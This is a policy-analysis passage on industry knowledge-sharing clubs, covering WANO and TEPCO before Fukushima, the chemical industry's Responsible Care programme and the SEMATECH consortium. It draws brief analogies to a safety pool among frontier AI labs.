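Most of the knowledge seems to have moved east. In September 1991 the director of WANO's Moscow centre visited Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska. *Fort Calhoun Station* (Lukowski, 2017) recounts that he said he had never seen a plant able to provide such extensive training. He also watched an INPO evaluation, hoping to start a similar system at home. In 1994 the director of a Ukrainian plant came for ten days with six colleagues. He found that the two plants had the same main equipment but little else in common, and was especially impressed by how openly the Americans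 communicated. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility* reports that Russian engineers from Balakovo spent a week at San Onofre in California looking for technology and working methods to use at home.

It is harder to say what Western visitors learned. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* describes a July 1992 visit by six managers from the Hatch plant in Georgia to Smolensk, which had three reactors of the Chernobyl type. The managers could see how much of a danger such a plant posed to their industry, but it is unclear whether they took any methods home. To improve their own boiling-water reactors, American utilities looked to other strong operators. In 1995, INPO sent 13 of the utilities' experts to Finland and Spain, which people in the industry then considered the best in the world at running that type.

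In 1992 WANO also began sending international teams to review plants, first at Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors. By the end of 2009 its teams had visited every commercial nuclear plant at least once.

### Whether weaker plants caught up

In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, WANO's managing director Felgate (2011) reported that the industry's performance indicators had improved over 20 years and then levelled off for the last five. He added that the gap between the top and bottom quartiles had not closed.

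This is evidence against the claim that weaker operators learned the most, especially since indicators such as capacity factor have a ceiling, which should have narrowed the gap whoever learned the most. However, Felgate gave no figures for the gap, and his wording is consistent with it having narrowed without closing. The quartiles also cover the whole world, so they do not show how much Soviet-designed plants improved. Even a clear improvement there would be hard to credit to WANO, because Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, were paying for upgrades and training at the same plants.

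A gap may have persisted partly because many members made poor use of the pool. Felgate counted about 30 "silent units", reactors that reported no events, although WANO asked each for only one report a year. Of the most important events of 2010, 62% were directly related to experience the industry already had.

### What Blayais and Madras had shown

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from the electricity grid. A tsunami followed about 45 minutes later. It destroyed the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling, and 11 of the 12 emergency generators in service failed. Three reactors melted down. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assumed a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level in many parts of the site.

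*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) argues that TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had fallen behind international practice. Two earlier floods are central to the argument.

The first was at Blayais, on an estuary in south-western France, in December 1999. High tide and storm waves sent water over the plant's sea walls. The plant lost most of its power supplies, and at one reactor the flood disabled one of two pairs of essential cooling pumps. If the other pair had failed too, the reactor would have been in danger. French regulators treated this as a failure in how the country assessed hazards, and ordered all 19 nuclear power stations to re-examine their defences. The owner, Electricité de France, spent €110 million over seven years raising walls and waterproofing rooms. Belgium also reassessed its plants.

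Five years later, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at Madras, in India. The plant shut down safely and suffered no other damage, but the event showed that a single wave could disable the pumps that carry a reactor's heat away to the sea.

### What TEPCO did with the warnings

TEPCO studied the Blayais flood but drew the wrong lesson. According to the company's own inquiry, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), its staff looked only at why the French walls had failed. The designers had allowed for the highest tide but not for waves on top of it. TEPCO's staff believed Japanese designs already took account of the worst conceivable tides and tsunamis, so they took the matter no further. They did not consider that a flood, whatever its cause, could easily knock out all of a plant's power.

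TEPCO made a similar mistake after Taiwan's Maanshan plant lost all power in 2001 because its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO told regulators that such an accident was very unlikely at its own plants because it inspected and maintained them properly, and the regulators accepted this.

The Madras flood got even less attention because it was rated level 0, the lowest level on the international scale of nuclear events. TEPCO looked into making its pumps more watertight in the long term but did not ask what would happen if a plant lost them.

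NISA took Madras more seriously and, from January to July 2006, held a study group on flooding, which TEPCO attended as an observer. The group found that water one metre above ground level would enter the buildings and disable electrical equipment. According to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), an August 2006 paper gave 14 metres as the height of a tsunami that could do this at Fukushima.

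TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) points out in the company's defence that the group had not considered how likely such a flood was. NISA later asked utilities to consider protecting vulnerable pumps, but did not mention flooded buildings. NISA also wanted the request to reach the companies' top managers. At TEPCO, the request went to the general manager of the nuclear division, and the company mentions no one higher. A trainee at TEPCO headquarters worked out countermeasures for one of the Fukushima reactors. Nobody there evaluated them seriously at the time, though TEPCO later judged some of them useful.

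TEPCO also missed a set of American precautions entirely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators required plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. The preparations closely resembled what workers at Fukushima had to improvise, such as pumping in water from fire engines and running gauges off spare batteries. TEPCO had an office in Washington, its staff visited American plants, and WANO teams reviewed its own. It learned of the measures through none of these. Security was one obstacle, as the American authorities had published little about them. (An American expert told Acton and Hibbs that the US government had encouraged Japan to do something similar, so Japanese officials may have known more than TEPCO did.)

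TEPCO stopped expanding its precautions against severe accidents in 2002. It believed there was no new knowledge on the subject, and its periodic reviews had found its reactors no worse than foreign ones. In effect, it assumed it had almost nothing left to learn from abroad. TEPCO's inquiry later blamed "arrogance and overconfidence".

Whether TEPCO was a leader is debatable. Its top executives resigned in 2002 after the company admitted falsifying safety records. But Japanese plants were well protected against earthquakes, and a company's confidence about a hazard it handles well may carry over to one on which it is behind.

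One accident can't show how often strong operators make this mistake, especially since people have studied TEPCO's decisions so closely because they ended in disaster. Acton and Hibbs acknowledge that warnings are much easier to spot in hindsight. But before the corroded reactor lid was discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002, Americans had also wrongly dismissed some foreign experience with similar parts as irrelevant to US reactors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. After Fukushima, WANO's chairman said the industry as a whole had been overconfident (*Nuclear safety chief calls for reform*, Physics Today, 2011).

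### Knowledge without action

The obvious objection is that TEPCO already knew about the risk. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the result, considered the cost of a sea wall, which was tens of billions of yen, and in 2009 asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method. They did not give the figure to the regulator, NISA, until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. An interim report by the Japanese government's investigation committee, quoted by Acton and Hibbs, found that neither TEPCO nor the regulators had taken precautions against a severe accident caused by such a tsunami.

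TEPCO's inquiry found that staff and managers had strong motives for inaction. They feared that admitting a risk would help opponents who were suing to revoke a plant's permit, lead to a long shutdown, or prompt regulators to demand expensive changes. Pooling information would not by itself remove any of these motives.

The objection is largely right about the tsunami calculation but weaker for the American measures, which TEPCO did not know about. Those measures would have been useful whatever the height of the wave, so the company could have adopted them without settling the argument over its calculation. Failing to act is also not entirely separate from misjudging a lesson, because a firm that expects a lesson to be expensive has a reason to decide that it does not apply. TEPCO's inquiry found that worries about cost and extra work had made its staff passive when they investigated foreign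 accidents.

Another Japanese company did act, and was partway through flood-proofing two seawater pump pits at its Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles south of Fukushima, when the tsunami struck. The unfinished pit flooded, disabling the cooling pump for one emergency generator. The finished pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for two other generators.

A pool can make its members more likely to act on its lessons by checking what they do with them. WANO had less power to do this than INPO, and its reviews covered how members ran their plants but not the plants' design or location. A review team could have found TEPCO's operations excellent without considering the height of its sea defences.

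### How WANO tightened its reviews

Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked every member to check its readiness for floods, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Within two months it had replies covering every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima's two plants. Operators reported 218 cases in which equipment needed in an earthquake was not rated to withstand one, and 203 in which procedures were missing, out of date or not yet in use. These numbers do not separate strong operators from weak ones, but strong operators also had work to do. Electricité de France had already improved its flood defences after the flood at Blayais, yet one estimate cited by Acton and Hibbs put the cost of its further work at €10 billion.

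In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously for stricter rules, with sanctions for those that did not comply. Felgate, the World Nuclear Association, Dalrymple, who interviewed WANO's leaders in 2013, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on* describe the main changes:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target time between reviews of a plant | 6 years | 4 years, with a follow-up after 2 |
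| Reviews of a member's head office | Some members | Every member by 2018 |
| Emergency preparedness | Not a core part of reviews | A core part |
| Plant design | Outside the reviews | Reviewers use design information but do not evaluate the design |
| Units that never report events | About 30 (2011) | None (2013) |
| WANO staff | 170 (2011) | Nearly 400 (planned for 2014) |

Compliance seems to have improved. In 2011, 21 stations had missed even the six-year target for reviews, some by several years. By 2018, WANO said that every member was getting a review every four years. Its chairman, Regaldo, said that it had also made some of its Fukushima recommendations mandatory and had its review teams check them.

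Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. WANO's president proposed in 2012 that it publish its reviews, but Regaldo told Dalrymple that people speak differently when they know their words will be public. The end of the silent units also does not prove that members report everything. In February 2012, four months after the vote, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its main power for 12 minutes, and the station manager hid this from the regulator and his own company (Felgate, 2012, *Post-Fukushima WANO*).

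WANO also never fully closed the gap that mattered most at Fukushima, its lack of plant design reviews. In 2013 its leaders were finding it difficult to carry out their plan to examine designs, and in 2018 it still did not evaluate them or recommend changes.

### When a leader misjudges its own gain

Outside reviewers can sometimes find what a capable operator has missed. After Fukushima, managers at the Ohi plant of Kansai Electric, another large Japanese utility, worked hard to meet new safety rules. WANO's *Peer Review* describes how this work unexpectedly made the plant worse at managing safety during shutdowns. A WANO team discovered the problem in 2015, and the managers then made changes. Kansai already took an interest in pooled knowledge, since one of its executives had sat on the commission that proposed WANO's reforms.

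A firm has to decide whether to join before it sees the lessons, so it may miss out if it underestimates them. In the example of the hundred lessons, the leader stood to gain 14 when the unequal firms' knowledge was scattered. Suppose that fees and leakage offset the value of five lessons, and that shared fate gives the leader no extra reason to join. If it wrongly believes that the others have nothing to teach it, it will stay out and miss a net gain worth nine lessons.

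TEPCO belonged to WANO, as every commercial operator did, despite its low opinion of foreign lessons. That opinion only affected how it used the lessons it received. A leading firm with less at stake in other firms' accidents could undervalue their lessons before joining such a group, and would then have no review team to point out the error.

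## Chemical companies and the Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's main programme of voluntary commitments on safety and the environment. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Members of the US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified the American version in October 1989.

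Unlike INPO and WANO, Responsible Care had many non-members to compare with its members. Fewer than one in ten American chemical firms took part in 1990, and American plants have to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Researchers could therefore study which firms joined, whether membership made them cleaner, and how much an accident at one firm harmed the others.

### What members agreed to

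In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a Dow vice president who drew the same conclusion as the nuclear utilities: "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

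The association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices in areas such as plant safety, pollution, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes listed what companies should work on but required no particular level of performance. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could achieve by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

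Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first, nobody from outside had to check the report. The association had expelled no company for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

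Responsible Care also pooled knowledge. Its tenth principle committed members to share experiences and help others, and the association held workshops on good practice. But weaker firms may not have learned the most. A study of 16 mid-sized companies, which King and Lenox cite, found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme, and that information flowed more easily among the more advanced ones. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) reports that some companies merely documented what they already did, while others with strong practices used the programme to go further. Sixteen companies are too few to settle the matter, but a firm may need some expertise before it can use other firms' lessons.

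### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They measured each total against what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. They compared the association's members with all the chemical firms outside it.

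Responsible Care members were larger and better known than non-members, and more of their business was in chemicals. They also tended to work in dirtier lines of business and to pollute more than similar firms in the same line. The line of business mattered more, so members were not simply the worst-run plants. On King and Lenox's figures, a one-standard-deviation difference in the dirtiness of a firm's line of business had nearly three times as much effect on membership as the same difference in its pollution relative to its peers.

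Many of the 1990 members had probably joined the association for its lobbying, before the programme existed. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are therefore better evidence of which companies the programme attracted. They also polluted more than comparable non-members, though the difference was smaller.

Membership did not speed up improvement. Measured against similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap remained significant after they allowed for fixed differences.

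The evidence that membership slowed firms' improvement is weaker. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, or public pressure may have shifted to firms outside the programme. Members and non-members together cut their toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were also improving.

### Adverse selection

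King and Lenox attribute the pattern of membership to adverse selection, the tendency of a loosely policed programme to attract firms that want its good reputation without earning it. After an accident, for example, a member could cite its participation as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. This protection is most valuable to firms that expect accidents and lawsuits.

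Suppose, for example, that membership costs $1 million a year, and that the club's good name is worth $5 million a year to a heavy polluter and $2 million to a clean firm. If nobody checks compliance, the polluter gains $4 million a year by joining and the clean firm gains $1 million, so both join. Outsiders then notice how many members pollute heavily, and the good name loses three quarters of its value. The polluter still gains $0.25 million a year, but the clean firm now loses $0.5 million a year and leaves.

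Now suppose the club audits its members and expels those that fail, and that meeting the standard would cost the polluter $6 million a year. Even if the good name kept its full value, the polluter would lose $2 million by joining, so it stays out. The clean firm already meets the standard and still gains $1 million.

The dirtier firms that joined Responsible Care did not improve faster than similar firms outside it. A more charitable explanation for their joining is that they had the most to learn from pooled safety knowledge, but if they had joined to learn and succeeded, they should have improved faster. Adverse selection is therefore more plausible, though they could also have joined in good faith and learned little.

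King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving, the last step of the calculation, or that dirty ones were rushing to join.

### Whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins

Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade-association programmes, using more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises the results. Higher-polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling non-compliant members, and the less successful ones did not.

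This fits the theory, but four programmes is a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. Lenox himself presents the role of expulsion as speculation. Pressure from customers is an obvious alternative explanation. Nash notes that the textile firms in their industry's optional programme tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. These firms had a commercial reason to be clean whether or not an association could expel them.

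Customers can also make a club stricter, as happened with the chemical distributors' association. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that distributed their products, and distributors grew tired of a different audit for each supplier. Their association therefore set up a single audit by outside inspectors and made it compulsory. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing an earlier review of their policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. The manufacturers' association maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

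A large manufacturer can stop doing business with a distributor that ignores its standards. It has much less power over a competitor, which can resign from the association. Nash suggests that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

### What an accident cost other firms

Barnett and King's study is a rare attempt to measure how much an accident at one chemical firm affects the others. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone. For each accident, they used a firm's usual relationship with the stock market to predict how its shares would have moved without the accident, then compared this with how they actually moved over the next five days. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

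The losses below are for firms in the same line of business as the plant that had the accident:

| Period | Loss of share value after an average accident elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After the start of Responsible Care | Negligible |

For a firm worth $10 billion, 1.1% is $110 million. This corresponds to L, the amount a firm loses when another firm has an accident. It is a net figure, because share prices also reflect any customers the firm expects to win from the one that had the accident. So in the late 1980s, the shared damage was larger than the competitive benefit. Over the whole period, the firms responsible for the accidents lost only about 1%.

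L also varied widely. Bhopal nearly quadrupled the cost of much smaller accidents at unrelated firms, so an industry that has not yet had a comparable disaster may have little idea how much an accident at one firm could hurt the others. The average accident injured only three or four workers, so we can't use these figures to estimate what a second disaster on Bhopal's scale would have cost.

Other things besides Responsible Care changed after 1989. Memories of Bhopal may have faded, for example, though Barnett and King found no significant effect when they tested for this. Their better evidence comes from comparing accidents at association members' plants with accidents at non-members' plants. Before the programme, other firms lost about one percentage point more after an accident at a member's plant. Afterwards this extra loss disappeared, which a general fading of memory would not easily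 explain.

Barnett and King suggest that greater openness made the difference. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, which may have made people less likely to suspect hidden dangers across the industry after an accident. Barnett and King did not measure this communication, so their explanation is a guess.

The programme was a public good for the industry because non-members benefited from it as much as members. It reduced the damage that a member's accident did to others, but it gave members no extra protection from accidents elsewhere.

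The programme also seems to have reduced L, the loss that an accident at one firm causes each of the others. If better public relations bring L close to zero, a firm gains almost nothing from preventing an accident at another firm's plant. A club that protects its industry's reputation well can therefore weaken its members' reason to care about one another's safety.

### Emissions and accidents

Emissions are an imperfect measure of safety. A plant can release very little in normal operation and still be at risk of an explosion. King and Lenox used emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm.

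*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examines 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that each killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. Responsible Care members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But if riskier firms were more likely to join, this comparison makes the programme look worse than it was.

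To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a regulation on hazardous air pollutants. Firms already required by law to cut these pollutants were more likely to join, because they had less extra to do to meet the programme's own request for cuts. The regulation should have had little direct effect on accidents. By comparing firms that the regulation affected to different degrees, they estimated that membership reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 a year per 100 plants.

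The direction of this result is more believable than its size. It is significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually had. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

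The same two researchers found the opposite for pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. They attribute the difference to how much each improvement benefits the firm financially. Accidents are expensive, and closer attention from managers can prevent some of them cheaply. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring in no money. If they are right, members applied the profitable lessons and neglected the others, and King and Lenox's results are a poor guide to whether a club can prevent accidents.

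### The programme's defence and its reforms

Critics of the early research could point out that it missed the programme's best results, which would not show up in a plant's emissions. All 16 companies in the interview study had begun to demand more of their distributors, and nearly all had involved more employees in local community relations.

The association also tightened the programme. In 1994 it introduced voluntary reviews by teams of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000. Reviewers checked that a company had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan was any good. In 1996 the association's board began to learn which members were behind, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. Some companies reportedly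 resigned under the pressure.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended the programme against criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. He also said the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The changes addressed the complaint about weak enforcement, but neither they nor the summit's recognition showed that members had improved faster than other firms.

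Certification by outside auditors became mandatory in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. They could do that research only because the government made every plant's emissions public. The accident and pollution studies both end in 2001, so they don't show how well certification has worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without such certification.

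### A club of mostly weaker firms

Responsible Care shows that a club can survive with many weak members. The largest chemical companies stayed, unlike the leader in the nested example with 100 lessons. Lenox argues that firms such as Dow and DuPont accepted others' free riding because they had so much at stake in the industry's reputation, and that the programme would probably have ended if they had left. They stayed because of their size and exposure, whether or not they knew the most about safety.

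A small, clean firm, by contrast, benefited from the industry's better reputation without joining, and Lenox suggests that joining a group of heavier polluters might have harmed the firm's own reputation. An AI club without the frontier labs might likewise struggle to attract careful developers.

Expelling weak members would improve the club's reputation, but it would also cut off the firms that may most need its safety lessons and whose accidents could hurt everyone else. A club could instead send safety warnings to every member, or even to every firm in the industry, and certify only the members that pass an outside audit. Weak firms could then join to learn without benefiting from the reputation of stronger ones. In return for their fees, the stronger firms would get a certificate that non-members could not, even if they learned nothing new.

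## American chipmakers and the SEMATECH consortium

American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987. It pooled knowledge about manufacturing, not safety, and an accident at one member's factory would have done the others little harm. But most members were rivals, so they had far more to lose by sharing than nuclear utilities in separate regions did. Frontier labs are more like the chipmakers in that respect.

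### Why the chipmakers joined

By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in the world market for memory chips, partly because a larger share of the chips in each Japanese batch worked, which made them cheaper to produce. When computer sales slumped, the price of memory fell by 70% between 1984 and 1985, according to *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Most American producers then stopped making the most common type of memory chip.

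The Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers and agreed to help pay for a joint response. Congress had relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make joint research easier. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* lists 13 member companies in 1987 and 14 in 1988, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Together the members made about 80% of America's chips.

The consortium had a budget of roughly $200 million a year. The government matched the members' contributions up to $100 million a year, initially for five years. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5% of them, while one with sales of $4 billion would have paid less than 0.4%. Large firms also reputedly had more say over the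 research. These terms favored large firms over small ones.

### From processes to equipment

SEMATECH's original plan was to develop better chipmaking methods in a shared factory, which members could then use in their own factories. It built the shared factory in Austin, Texas, in 32 weeks and staffed it partly with engineers on loan from the members. It planned three generations of technology, which would shrink the smallest features on a chip from 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to 0.5 and then 0.35.

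In its second year, SEMATECH began shifting its money to the companies that supply chipmakers with machines and materials. It signed its first research contract with a supplier in the spring of 1989. The original budget had set aside 15–20% for outside contracts, and the 1990 plan raised this to 35%. By 1991, equipment projects took more than half of the budget. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) concludes that the original aims proved hard to achieve, and that the new ones were more modest but produced significant results.

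According to Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998), the change came mainly because members did not want to share manufacturing processes that were critical to competing with one another. The large members were also spending far more on their own processes than SEMATECH was, and would not lend it their best engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991).

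SEMATECH's chief executive, Robert Noyce, gave a different explanation, saying that the suppliers had turned out to be in much worse condition than expected. This was partly true, as Japanese firms had taken the lead in several important machines. But Webre points out that American suppliers still had the largest share of the world market overall, and that their acute problems were mostly in lithography, the step that projects a circuit's pattern onto silicon. Noyce also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve his members holding back.

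Webre suggests that much of the process knowledge would have been useless to other members anyway. IBM's chips had 0.8-micron features while Rockwell's had 1.8-micron features, and by the time Rockwell caught up, the 0.8-micron methods would be out of date. Texas Instruments could already work at the smaller scale but used different techniques, developed largely in Japan. A leader's knowledge may be worth less to a laggard than the hundred-lessons example assumes, because the laggard may not be able to use it yet. Unlike their processes, the members' machines were largely the same.

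Two of the strongest firms, IBM and AT&T, did share valuable designs. Each gave SEMATECH its latest technology for a different type of memory chip. Both made chips mainly or entirely for their own products, so they had few chip customers to lose. IBM also bought many of its chips from other companies and stood to benefit if those companies became more efficient. This fits von Hippel's account of trade in know-how, in which a firm shares more readily when exclusivity is worth little to it.

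### How the equipment projects worked

SEMATECH paid some suppliers to develop new machines and others to improve existing ones. In a joint development project, it usually contributed no more than a quarter to a third of the money. The supplier paid the rest and owned the resulting technology, while SEMATECH's members got the first chance to buy the machine. SEMATECH also tested how well machines performed and told suppliers that had lost a bid what they needed to improve.

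In one unusual case, SEMATECH bought 16 lithography machines from an American supplier, GCA, and distributed them to members to try out. This let GCA learn what its largest potential customers thought of the machines. A chipmaker could give this feedback without revealing its whole manufacturing process.

Suppliers also had secrets, and they worried that these would reach their competitors. Ham and colleagues report that SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects from its shared factory to the suppliers' own plants.

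At first, equipment developed with SEMATECH's help was close to a pure club good, because suppliers could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH suspended this rule in late 1991 after suppliers and non-members complained, leaving members with only a head start of six to nine months on new machines.

### What the leading firms gained

Intel estimated that SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. It is hard to know how much the company would have saved without the consortium.

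GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) reports interviews with executives from seven SEMATECH members, including Intel and IBM. All seven said the consortium's results had helped improve their operations. Four of their companies had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, and two had used its designs to build new factories. Five executives thought the most effective way to pass on knowledge was to lend engineers to SEMATECH, typically for two years.

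Even so, the interviewees were friendly to SEMATECH. All of them sat on its technical advisory board, and they were only half of the board's members. One came from LSI Logic, which announced less than a year after the interviews that it was leaving the consortium.

Share prices offer a more independent measure. Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan of how the stock market reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but the announcements had little effect on companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained. One plausible explanation is that cheaper chips benefit everyone who uses them, while competition forces chip sellers to pass much of the saving on to their customers.

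Leading chipmakers also wanted help with a cost they had previously borne alone. The industry periodically moves to larger silicon wafers, which requires new machines. Intel had led one such change and IBM the next, each subsidising the suppliers. Representatives of both told Ham and colleagues that the cost outweighed the advantage of being first. For the move to 300-millimetre wafers, SEMATECH set up a project in 1995 with 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies funded it without government money and agreed on common standards with a parallel Japanese group. Suppliers had built ten different systems for carrying wafers of the previous size, and the chipmakers limited them to two for the new size.

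SEMATECH's equipment projects suggest a way around the problem of nested knowledge, because they produced knowledge that no member had yet, such as how a new machine performs. Even a company that already knows everything its rivals do can benefit from a test that nobody has run.

### Whether members did less research

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending, including their contributions to the consortium. They used financial data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993. Only six were SEMATECH members, partly because the sample did not include companies such as IBM, whose main business was not chips.

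The study measured each firm's research spending as a percentage of sales, controlling for the firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year. In the main results, SEMATECH membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The study took 1.4 points as typical, which came to about $300 million a year based on the sample members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

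This fall in spending could mean that members wasted less money or that they tried less hard. Suppose that 14 firms would each have spent $1 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once and shares the results, spending falls by $13 million and every firm knows as much as it would have otherwise. Suppose instead that each firm would have spent its $1 million investigating a different problem, and that 13 of them drop their projects because they expect the consortium to do the work. Spending still falls by $13 million, but 13 problems go uninvestigated.

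Irwin and Klenow favour the explanation that members avoided duplicating one another's research. The alternative they consider is that SEMATECH committed firms to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to the others. In that case, spending should have risen by up to $100 million, the amount that members contributed. They conclude that a consortium that only reduces duplication doesn't need a subsidy, because the savings are reason enough for firms to form one.

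Flamm and Wang argue that a fall in research spending does not prove that firms have avoided duplicating work. Firms that coordinate may also agree to do less research if, for example, it mainly wins customers from their rivals. And avoiding duplication does not always reduce spending, because sharing the preliminary work can make further projects worth starting. The saving may also be smaller than it looks because, as *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, firms still need their own researchers to understand and apply what a consortium finds.

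The estimate itself also had problems. Flamm and Wang found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results and misreported others. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang compared the six members only with the other broad chipmakers in the sample, they still estimated a fall in research spending, but it was no longer statistically significant. Adding more firms and five more years of data left the results very uncertain. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but $300 million should be treated as a rough guess.

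The difference between these explanations would matter a great deal for a safety pool. A lab that stopped repeating other labs' tests could spend the money on new ones, but a lab might also cut its safety team because the pool seemed to be handling the problem. An evaluator would need to look at which projects the labs dropped as well as how much they spent.

The best evidence that SEMATECH was worthwhile is that its members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before. This shows that they valued the consortium, but not that it would have started without the subsidy.

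### Firms that left and firms that stayed out

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had abandoned its original goal of developing processes for more advanced chips and was now giving cash to equipment companies. This change made it easier for rivals to cooperate, but it ended the work these members wanted. The firms that left were not necessarily behind their rivals, since Micron was one of the few American firms that had kept making memory chips when most gave up.

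Large members could use the threat of leaving to influence the research. Motorola gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw unless SEMATECH's priorities moved closer to its own, according to Tech Monitor. Motorola was contributing $20 million a year at the time.

Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker that never joined, was SEMATECH's best-known critic. Its executives said that it could not afford the fees or spare its best engineers for a year or more. Its chief executive, T. J. Rodgers, also objected to what he called "kick-back contracts" that sent SEMATECH's money back to its own members, such as a joint project between Intel and the equipment maker Applied Materials. SEMATECH replied that only 4–5% of its equipment money went back to members.

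Suppliers without contracts had a different complaint. Robert Graham, who ran the equipment maker Novellus, said SEMATECH acted as a kingmaker by backing one company for each technology, usually the biggest. This was an exaggeration, at least in lithography, where SEMATECH funded two companies. But SEMATECH's members made up about 80% of the suppliers' American customer base, according to GAO, so a supplier it overlooked could suffer badly.

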